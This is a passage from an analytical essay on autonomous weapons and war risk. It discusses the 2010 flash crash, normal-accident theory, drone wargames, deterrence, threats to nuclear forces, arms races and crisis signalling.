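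The model is simpler than real weapons, which run out of ammunition and may respond heavily to large provocations but not at all to small ones. In that case, most incidents would die out and a few would grow very fast. A gain measured by day may also not hold at night. The model still shows that two armies can each know their own weapon well without knowing whether an exchange between them would grow or shrink. It does not estimate the probability of war.

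### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

People who worry about fast escalation often compare it to the "flash crash", in which automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. Prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greece. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion.

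According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, the program was set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". High volume usually means that there are many buyers. But much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth, using computers that buy and sell within fractions of a second.

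These fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, 49 per cent of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume would call for selling roughly 2,400 more contracts, although the fast traders had absorbed almost none.

The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 573 points in five minutes, to 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close, and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, as Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress. She was the chair of the SEC. The fall temporarily wiped out over a trillion dollars, by the estimate in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*

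One company's shares opened above $40, traded at a cent, and then closed above $40. According to Schapiro, some investors had left orders to sell at the best available price, and some dealers had posted offers to buy at a cent as placeholders they never expected anyone to accept. When the real buyers disappeared, the computers matched the sell orders with these offers. Each rule was harmless until it interacted with the other, as with the drones in the valley. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped these sales.

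The crash did not require any of the fast traders' programs to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found no significant change in the fast traders' trading pattern from the previous three days while prices fell, although the market around them had changed. The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. Shortly before the fall ended, they quickly sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and prices dropped further. In an early draft, the researchers concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made the market more volatile.

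The causes of the crash are still in dispute. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". The US government later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel, but some researchers doubt that his orders could have caused it. Investigators had records of every trade and could demand more. After a clash between two secret weapon systems, each government would have only its own records and little reason to share them.

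### Complex and tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought two properties make a system prone to accidents that no single fault explains. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, where one event follows another quickly, with little slack for recovery. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

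Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. A reading from another instrument made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so people have time to fix a mistake such as a double-booked room.

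In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces, the political scientist Scott Sagan described an incident in which slack kept a false alarm from launching nuclear-armed aircraft. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it signalled pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. Nobody had foreseen that an intruder at one base could trigger a launch order at another. The aircraft needed a few minutes to take off, which gave an officer time to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stop them.

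Two opposing autonomous forces would have both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, since neither side can see the other's software and both react quickly. They would also form a single system with two owners, so nobody would be responsible for the safety of the whole.

Some researchers think Perrow was too gloomy. Todd La Porte and others studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do fast and dangerous work with few serious accidents, and credited this safety record to redundancy, training and constant practice. Armies could apply these methods to their own autonomous weapons, but they can't practise with the enemy's. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a government can use it to identify worrying arrangements but not to work out whether the chance of a war is one in 100 or one in 1,000.

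### Who could stop a flash war?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written widely on autonomous weapons, uses the term "flash war" for fighting that escalates too fast for people to control. CNAS (2018), the Washington think tank where he works, says in a summary of one of his articles that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices move too quickly.

One such mechanism helped to end the flash crash. At 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m., the futures exchange's software stopped trading in E-mini contracts for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and rose by more than 40 points over the next three minutes, according to testimony to the Senate on behalf of the exchange (Duffy, 2010). The halt worked because every order for the contract went through the same exchange, so nobody could gain by continuing to trade while others waited. Many individual shares, which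 traded elsewhere, kept falling for a while.

The exchanges also cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators soon fixed some of the weaknesses. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In war, no one can cancel a missile strike afterwards, and armies have no shared exchange that could halt both sides.

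The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests giving military AI circuit breakers of its own. This seems worth trying, but a country whose drones stop firing for five seconds has to trust that the other side's drones will stop too. The two governments could agree on a signal beforehand, though each would worry that the other might fake the signal to attack unopposed for five seconds.

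Defense One (2015) proposes keeping a human in the decision loop to interrupt escalation. Its example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not alert his superiors. Petrov had minutes to think, and a person with only half a second can't do the same job. Speed also contributed to escalation in a wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

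Kyle Bogosian, who has defended autonomous weapons against critics such as Aguirre, accepts that they will probably make escalation worse, but thinks the critics exaggerate. He argues that flash firefights need not become wars, just as flash crashes need not become recessions, and that a government can pay for machines its drones destroyed but cannot make up for dead soldiers. He adds that fast defences may discourage surprise attacks, because an attacker can no longer count on slow human reactions.

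The 2010 crash fits his argument well. The Dow closed only 3.2 per cent down, and there was no recession. But share prices recovered partly because buyers could see that the prices were absurd and make money by correcting them. After a firefight, leaders would also have good reasons to stop, since war is expensive, but they might not agree on who had started it or whether it was an accident.

Bogosian is right that a firefight does not automatically become a war. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) imagine border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on one another, after which someone decides to begin or escalate a conflict. People can still make that decision at their own pace if there is time. They may feel there is no time if the firefight has destroyed something vital, such as the radars that warn of a nuclear attack.

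The damage therefore depends largely on what the weapons can reach in the first 13 seconds. In an empty valley, the worst result may be the loss of some drones, but in a strait where both navies keep crewed ships, the weapons could kill several hundred sailors before either government knew anything had happened.

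## Does putting fewer soldiers at risk make war more likely?

A government can risk a few drones more easily than several hundred sailors, so critics of autonomous weapons expect governments to take military risks more often once machines do most of the fighting. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues briefly that an aggressive country faces less scrutiny at home if it can attack without endangering its own soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues develop the argument at length in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024).

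Autonomous weapons could make war more likely even if they worked well and killed no more civilians than human soldiers do, which is an optimistic assumption. Armed forces are already planning to take soldiers out of direct combat. When fewer soldiers die in an attack, the leader who ordered it loses less political support, so leaders have reason to order some attacks they would previously have rejected.

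Putting fewer soldiers at risk makes an invasion of a much weaker country easier to justify to voters, because few of the dead will be from their own country. Between countries of similar strength, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more "low intensity" conflicts, any of which could grow into a wider war.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also think that better weapons will make the problem worse. Crude robots can replace only a few soldiers, so a government that uses them still has to send the rest and explain their deaths. Better robots might replace nearly all of them, and if they also kill fewer civilians, the government has one less reason to hesitate before going to war. Better engineering could reduce the errors and misfires described in the previous sections, but it can't solve this problem. They therefore propose that no army should field combat units made up entirely of machines, so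 that governments would still have to risk their own soldiers' lives.

Fewer soldiers on the battlefield also means fewer witnesses, so a government can more easily hide a war crime, or a whole campaign, from its public. Its leaders may themselves hear less about how badly the weapons perform, and leaders who overestimate their weapons are more likely to start a war they can't win.

An opponent who can't kill the attacker's soldiers may look for other people to kill. Weak states and armed groups often try to make an invader leave by killing its soldiers. This doesn't work against an army of machines, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that terrorism and assassination will take its place. The case of Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in May 2010, offers some support for this, because he gave American drone strikes as one of his reasons. But he also mentioned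 the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which the United States was fighting with soldiers.

### Body armour and other objections

In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian replies that the same reasoning would also be an argument against body armour and medics. Bogosian, who has served in an artillery unit, calls the logic "a little bit gross" because it relies on ordinary soldiers dying to make politicians more careful.

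Comparing autonomous weapons with body armour is a fair test of consistency, but it doesn't show that their effect on the likelihood of war is small. Someone could accept that body armour makes war slightly more likely and still favour it because it saves many soldiers. Whether autonomous weapons can be justified in the same way depends on how many soldiers they save and how many wars they add. They can also replace soldiers in combat, whereas soldiers in body armour can still be killed, and even a few deaths can change a government's policy. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced within days that the United States would leave Somalia.

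Bogosian's second objection is that soldiers' deaths are only one of many restraints on governments. Governments also worry about their security, their hold on power, international law and the safety of their own civilians. They might also be reluctant to risk an expensive robot army. He concedes, though, that governments may try much harder to avoid losing soldiers than to avoid losing equipment.

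He also questions whether a greater willingness to fight is always bad. He expects the effect to be largest in foreign interventions, and thinks that long campaigns to stabilise a country do good at least half the time. Rwanda gives his view some support. Six months after Mogadishu, the United States sent no troops to stop the genocide there, partly because it feared another Somalia. But machines that make such interventions easier will also make it easier to invade a neighbour for its territory.

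Bogosian notes that remotely controlled vehicles keep soldiers out of danger just as well as autonomous ones. His opponents, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, accept that their argument about putting fewer soldiers at risk applies to both. A treaty that only required a human to approve every shot would therefore do little to address their concern.

### How many more wars would it take?

Bogosian also calculated how much more frequent wars would have to become before automation caused more deaths than it prevented. Suppose an average war kills D people, and a share c of them are civilians. If both sides replace all their soldiers with machines and nothing else changes, each war kills only the civilians, or cD people. If wars then become k times as frequent, kcD people die for every D who died before, so total deaths rise only if k is greater than 1/c.

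If civilians are half of the dead, the number of wars would have to more than double for total deaths to rise. If civilians are three quarters of the dead, an increase of more than a third would be enough, though Bogosian thinks even that is unlikely. The threshold varies widely between wars. By his figures, civilians were about 0.3 per cent of the dead in the Falklands War of 1982 and between 73 and 84 per cent in Kosovo. Wars like the Falklands would have to become about 300 times as frequent for total deaths to rise, but wars like Kosovo only 1.2 to 1.4 times.

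The calculation assumes that each war kills as many civilians as before. Automated wars could kill more if they lasted longer because no soldiers were dying and voters stopped paying attention. If they killed 50 per cent more civilians, the threshold in the half-and-half case would fall from a doubling in the frequency of wars to an increase of a third. If the machines were more accurate and killed 20 per cent fewer civilians, wars would have to become more than 2.5 times as frequent for total deaths to rise.

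It also assumes that wars do not grow larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 wars in 100 kill 10,000 people each and the other one kills a million. That war accounts for about half of all deaths. If automation doubled the chance of such a war to two in 100, the threshold would again fall from a doubling in the number of wars to an increase of about a third, even though every soldier survived. But if all the additional wars were small skirmishes, there could be a great many of them before total deaths rose.

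The third assumption in the calculation is that both sides replace all their soldiers with machines, and it matters most for wars against weak opponents. Bogosian's figures for the Iraq War are 4,800 coalition deaths, 35,000 Iraqi combatant deaths and 100,000 civilian deaths. If the coalition alone had replaced its soldiers, it would have prevented 4,800 of these 139,800 deaths, or about 3.4 per cent. An increase of about 4 per cent in the number of such wars would cancel that out. The number of wars therefore wouldn't have to double in this case, which is one of the two that worry Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

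In his earlier article, Bogosian assumed that half of a war's dead would be civilians. He calculated that robots would then raise total casualties only if governments valued the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines at more than a third of the total cost of a war. He thought either outcome was possible. Nobody has measured that share for autonomous weapons, and the nearest evidence comes from remotely piloted drones.

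### Are people readier to attack with drones?

The American drone campaign in Pakistan is probably the best example of the critics' argument. The United States was not officially at war there, and it is hard to imagine it sending soldiers across the border hundreds of times. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that about 421 drone strikes since 2004 killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people. But the campaign also supports Bogosian's point about other restraints. The number of strikes fell from about 120 in 2010 to 48 in 2012, although American pilots were never in danger. Criticism of civilian deaths had grown in Pakistan, and the US government tightened its rules.

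Opinion polls also suggest that drones make force more popular. In a CBS and New York Times poll of June 2014, 56 per cent of Americans favoured drone strikes against the Islamic State, and 43 per cent favoured attacks by crewed aircraft. A poll can't show why people prefer drones, so researchers use survey experiments, in which they randomly give people different versions of a story and compare their answers.

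The political scientist James Igoe Walsh and a co-author showed about 1,000 Americans five pairs of planned attacks each and asked which attack in each pair they preferred. The attacks differed in several ways, including weapon, target, chance of success and risk to civilians. People preferred drone strikes to attacks by ground troops but showed no clear preference between drones and crewed aircraft. A high risk to civilians or a good chance of success changed people's choices more than the switch from ground troops to drones did.

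Walsh later suspected that even this effect was overstated. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts that are especially dangerous for ground troops, so a person who reads about a drone strike may imagine a different kind of conflict from someone who reads about soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three new experiments in which the story led people to believe that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather, and support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

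This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people will support an attack simply because no soldier is at risk, but weaker evidence about wars. Someone who reads about a planned attack hasn't yet seen soldiers die, and casualties may matter more to whether a country keeps fighting than to whether it starts. A leader who expects voters to turn against a long war may decide not to begin it, even if those voters would have supported the first strike. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which reports an experiment in several countries, adds that earlier experiments on autonomous weapons used almost only American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval.

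### When the lost aircraft has no crew

Bogosian's remaining objection, that a lost machine gives less cause for revenge than a dead soldier, is better supported. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested it on 28 people with military experience. He divided them into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response to the same fictional crisis, in which a country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

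None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike on Katunia, while all three teams that had lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three that had lost a crew is one in 35. This suggests that the type of aircraft mattered, but seven games are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

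The discussions help to explain the result. Players on the drone teams made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". They still worried about looking weak, and their plans included diplomatic protests, a show of force and fighter escorts for future drones. On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two of the three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

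Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The difference therefore doesn't depend only on somebody dying.

The players all responded on behalf of the United States, with no live opponent who could retaliate and no voters to answer to. The scenario described the loss of a single unarmed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. Drones may therefore make shootdowns more common but each one less likely to lead to war.

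Several real incidents fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) describes a similar contrast in how NATO responds to Russian aircraft. NATO countries usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighters flew into Estonia in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

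The best-known case is from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said much the same: "We had nobody in the drone." The United States responded with a cyberattack.

But Trump said the next day that he had called off airstrikes on Iran only ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. By his own account, the expected Iranian deaths mattered to him as well as the absence of American ones. If the planned targets had been empty radar stations, he might have let the strikes go ahead.

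The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is less encouraging. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India attacked targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir with missiles on 7 May. Both countries then sent many drones across the border. Pakistan said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 Harops, which are loitering munitions related to the Harpy. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones over 36 places that night. By 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

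The drones may have let both governments retaliate for a couple of days without risking more pilots, but they may also have prolonged the fighting and spread it to new places. The two countries were using missiles, artillery and crewed aircraft in the same few days, so it is difficult to isolate the drones' effect. Having the option of fighting with drones did not keep the conflict limited to them.

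### More incidents, each less dangerous

Lin-Greenberg accepts part of the critics' argument. According to Dizikes, he thinks that drones have made leaders willing to use force in more situations, though the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* summarises a talk in which he described the result as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

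Whether this makes a large war more or less likely depends on whether the rise in the number of incidents outweighs the fall in the risk from each one. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a decade with crewed aircraft, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. That makes an average of 0.2 wars a decade. If drones cut the chance per incident to 0.4 per cent, the rivals could have up to 50 incidents a decade before the average rose above 0.2. With 40 incidents it would be 0.16, and with 60 it would be 0.24. These numbers are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones. Even if Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that force becomes more common, and Bogosian is right that each use of it becomes less dangerous, we still don't know whether war becomes more likely.

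### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

The evidence for restraint is about drones being shot down, so it is of little use in predicting how governments respond when drones attack. If an autonomous weapon sinks a ship and kills its crew, the victims' government has no reason to be calmer because the weapon had no one aboard. It may be less calm if it can't tell whether anyone ordered the attack.

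Restraint also depends on the loss being small. Lin-Greenberg expects it to weaken as losses mount, and sooner in countries with few drones. One of his players called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and for the US Air Force it was. A country that had replaced most of its army with machines couldn't accept losing half of them in an afternoon so easily, because it would have little left to defend itself with. It might also feel pressure to strike first.

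In other ways, experience with drones may lead us to underestimate the danger. Drones have mostly done the work of crewed aircraft, and the United States could already bomb weak opponents from the air at little risk to its pilots. They have not been able to occupy a city. Most American casualties in Iraq came during the occupation, after the quick invasion. Autonomous ground forces that could patrol streets and hold territory would remove a much larger political deterrent to war than drones have. They would also need fewer operators, so a government could run several such occupations at once. No army can yet occupy territory this way, and a population might resist machines more fiercely than it would resist soldiers.

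Public opinion could instead make leaders more reluctant to go to war with autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey of 28 countries from 2020 and 2021, in which about 61 per cent of adults opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. By contrast, majorities of Americans supported drone strikes on suspected terrorists in each of 13 polls from 2012 and 2013. A leader might therefore lose more public support by sending autonomous weapons than by sending piloted drones, at least until voters got used to the autonomous ones.

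## Do autonomous weapons weaken deterrence between armed rivals?

Public opinion does less to restrain a government that expects an equally strong rival to attack it. Peace between such rivals depends mainly on deterrence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue that autonomous weapons would weaken deterrence by rewarding surprise attacks, endangering nuclear forces and setting off an arms race. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban. They wrote before anyone had fielded the swarms that worry them most, so they reason from the Cold War and remotely piloted drones.

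### When it pays to strike first

Suppose a government in a crisis expects to lose 100 aircraft if its rival attacks first, 60 if it attacks first itself, and none if neither side attacks. Attacking first therefore reduces its expected losses only if it believes the chance of a rival attack is above 60 per cent. If a new weapon could destroy so much of the rival's air force in the first hour that the government would lose only 20 aircraft by attacking first, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The rival can do the same calculation, so each side has reason to raise its estimate of the chance that the other will attack.

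Altmann and Sauer expect swarms of small autonomous aircraft to weaken deterrence. A swarm puts no pilots at risk, costs little, and is hard to stop because it can attack from many directions at once. They accept that no single advantage would change much, since governments don't use a weapon just because it is cheap, but they think that together the advantages would strongly reward whoever attacked first. Their example is Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny American drones demonstrated in 2016. Drones of that size could carry a few hundred grams at most, which is enough to wreck a radar or kill a political leader but not to defeat an army.

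Speed adds to the pressure to strike first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, has warned that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose a war faster as well as win it faster, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Waiting to see whether an attack comes is much riskier for a government that might lose within hours than for one that would have weeks to recover from a first blow.

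But autonomy can also make surprise attacks less effective, because guns and interceptors can fire without waiting for a person. Suppose both sides in the example install such defences. A surprise attack now destroys 50 aircraft instead of 100. This leaves the defender better able to retaliate, so the attacker loses 40 aircraft instead of 20. The threshold is then 40 divided by 50, or 80 per cent, which is higher than before either side had autonomous weapons.

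When Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israel and its allies shot down nearly all of them, and Israel replied several days later with a small strike. Israel would have faced far more pressure to hit back hard if the missiles had killed thousands of people. But Iran had given plenty of warning and allied pilots shot down many of the drones, so the attack did not test automatic defence against a surprise attack.

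Altmann and Sauer doubt that defences will keep up, since armies are developing swarms partly to overwhelm them. Trinkunas and Lin say only that it is "at least theoretically possible" for new technologies to favour the defender. Governments have other remedies. After Israel's success against its aircraft in 1967, Egypt built concrete shelters for them, and Israel could not repeat that success in 1973.

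### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The consequences would be worse if autonomous weapons threatened nuclear forces. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, describes two ways a threat to second-strike forces could lead to nuclear use. Leaders who believe they can disarm their opponent may be tempted to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, while those who fear they are about to be disarmed may use theirs before they lose them.

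Missile submarines and the trucks that carry missiles on land are the hardest nuclear forces to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains how drones might watch the trucks continuously, and how sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect submarines passing through. Altmann and Sauer add that small armed drones might damage antennas or air intakes. An underwater drone that follows a submarine doesn't need to be armed, because it can guide another weapon to the target.

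Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a disarming attack. After a drone finds a launcher, the information has to reach a weapon and the weapon has to reach the launcher, which may have moved. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck could be anywhere within about 7 kilometres after 10 minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres, and after half an hour the area would be over 1,200. Trucks mostly keep to roads, which narrows the search. An armed drone already overhead would avoid most of the delay, but the drone would have to survive over hostile territory until the order to strike came.

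The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two would survive, and the attacker would have only about a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20. Even if the chance for each launcher were 99 per cent, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survived, and a single missile could destroy a city.

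The attempts would not be independent if the same software guided them all. Trinkunas and Lin point out that defenders can deceive sensors, and compare this to how protesters in Hong Kong dazzled surveillance cameras with lasers in 2019. If one such trick fooled every drone, most of the launchers might survive.

Submarines are even harder to track, because small underwater drones have little power and communicating under water is difficult. Horowitz thinks that watching even the narrow passages would take so many sensors that AI, batteries and electronics would all have to improve.

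These objections do not fully answer Altmann and Sauer, who argue that the mere possibility of a disarming attack would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. According to Trinkunas and Lin, a nervous government might let commanders in the field launch nuclear weapons without further orders, in case an attack cut them off from the capital. It might also wrongly conclude that a nuclear war had begun if an attack hit a communications network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The rival's missile defences could add to its fears, because a system that can stop ten missiles is of little use against 200 but may look adequate against the ten that survive a surprise attack.

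Ukraine tested part of this argument on 1 June 2025, when it attacked bases for Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with 117 small drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials reportedly thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of them. Pilots guided the drones remotely, but autonomous drones could do the same job. Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

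The attack supports the critics in one respect, because cheap drones reached part of one of the world's two largest nuclear forces. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. A country that relied on bombers alone might have reacted differently.

### An arms race in software

Altmann and Sauer draw on a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in which a weapon makes an arms race unstable if one side's deployment leads the other to respond, and that response leads the first side to deploy still more. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except in fields such as cyber warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines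 than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. A race can start this way even if neither government wants autonomous weapons, if each fears the other will have them.

Uncertainty about a rival's forces makes an arms race worse. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, which is partly why the United States built more of its own. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a few. A photograph can't show how many of a rival's drones are autonomous, because the difference may be a checkbox in the control software. If the rival has 1,000 drones that it could switch to autonomous operation, a cautious planner will prepare for 1,000 autonomous drones, and the rival's planners will do the same.

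On-site inspectors could not do much better. Altmann and Sauer think that no government would let foreigners examine its weapons software, and that one that did could change the software back within minutes of their leaving. They therefore suggest checking attacks afterwards. Each weapon would keep a record of the data it exchanged with its operators, and a secure device would store a time-stamped code calculated from that record. They call this device a "glass box" because its design would be public. If someone altered the record later, it would no longer match the code.

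Such a record could help show whether a person had approved a particular attack, but not whether a country would leave its drones' autonomy switched off in a major war, which is what a rival's planners most want to know.

Researchers also disagree about how far the weapons will spread. Altmann and Sauer expect them to spread easily because the parts are civilian and the software is easy to copy or steal. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, replies that weapons capable of challenging a leading army are complicated, and expects only the most advanced armed forces to build them in the near and medium term. Both views could be right if crude weapons spread quickly and more capable ones do not, though even a crude swarm may be enough to damage parked bombers.

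The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984) that an arms race can make war less likely by taking two rivals from a dangerous balance to a safer one. If each side has ten missiles, a surprise attack might destroy nearly all of the other side's, but if each has 1,000, enough would probably survive to make any attack suicidal. Disarmament can therefore be dangerous, because it may take the rivals back through the range in which a surprise attack could succeed.

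This argument applies to autonomous weapons that protect a country's means of retaliation, such as drones that guard a missile base, but not to drones that hunt for the rival's missiles, since more of those drones would leave the rival with fewer missiles to retaliate with. And if war came anyway, 1,000 missiles on each side would do far more damage than ten.

Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, also thinks some new technologies could strengthen defences or make rivals less afraid of each other, particularly if arms control limits the qualities of weapons rather than their numbers. For autonomous weapons, such limits might cover range and payload, which inspectors could measure without examining the software.

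### Was it an order or a malfunction?

To deter a rival, a government has to convince it that an attack would lead to war and that restraint would not. Leys uses five hypothetical crises to explore how autonomous weapons might interfere with these messages.

In the first scenario, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace, with several prominent politicians on board. Russia says its autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action. Leys thinks the doubt could help Washington, which doesn't want to fight Russia, by letting it treat the shootdown as an accident that calls for inspections rather than air strikes. He admits leaders might hold Russia responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility.

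A claim of malfunction is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same. Suppose analysts in Ankara initially think a malfunction is three times as likely as a deliberate attack. If Russia would blame the software in either case, its statement would leave the odds at three to one. Evidence that is hard to fake would help more. If a government would release convincing records after 80 per cent of real malfunctions, but could forge them after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, releasing them would raise the odds to 24 to one. A glass box might therefore help to calm a crisis even if it could not enforce a treaty.

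Rivals may not believe a true explanation. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the aircraft for a fighter. Many Iranian leaders thought the attack was deliberate. By some accounts, this helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq, because they believed the United States was about to join the war against them. Another government might have responded by attacking American ships instead.

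Autonomous weapons can also make a promise to defend an ally less credible. In another of Leys's scenarios, a congressional report recommends that the Pentagon replace American soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with autonomous sentries. There are too few soldiers to stop an invasion, but they deter one because "they can die", as the strategist Thomas Schelling put it, and their deaths would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. If robots took their place, South Korea might trust the American promise less and consider building nuclear weapons.

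The United States could try to restore that trust by programming the sentries to attack automatically and ignore any order to stop. But then a software fault or a large North Korean exercise might start the war the sentries were supposed to prevent.

In a different crisis, autonomous weapons might make a threat more believable. Leys imagines a president who threatens air strikes if a dictatorship attacks a refugee camp. The dictator has more reason to believe the threat if the strikes would put no pilots at risk. Autonomous weapons should therefore strengthen threats that rivals used to doubt because too many soldiers would die carrying them out, though they should also weaken promises that allies believed because soldiers' lives were at stake.

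A rival also has to believe that the fighting will stop if it agrees to peace. In Leys's last scenario, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, then loses the satellites it needs to call them back. During a ceasefire, one submersible sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off negotiations. Designers could add a timer that disarms each weapon after a few days without new orders, but an enemy could then disarm the whole force by jamming its communications for long enough.

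Leys presents the scenarios as illustrations and does not estimate how likely they are. Horowitz suggests addressing some of them with an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that accidents would be less likely to be mistaken for attacks. He expects this to work best in peacetime, and thinks the naval agreement reduced risk only mildly.

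### Fewer false alarms

Better software might also prevent a war by recognising a false alarm, and Horowitz argues that faster detection could give leaders more time to decide. But developers would have to train the software on simulated nuclear attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones.

Even a large fall in false alarms may not reduce the number of mistaken responses if operators come to trust the warning system more. Suppose an old system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and its operators distrust it so much that they would act on only one false alarm in 1,000. They would make one mistaken response in a million days. Now suppose a new system gives a false alarm once in 100,000 days, and its operators trust it enough to act on one false alarm in ten. They would also make one mistaken response in a million days, even though false alarms are a hundred times rarer.

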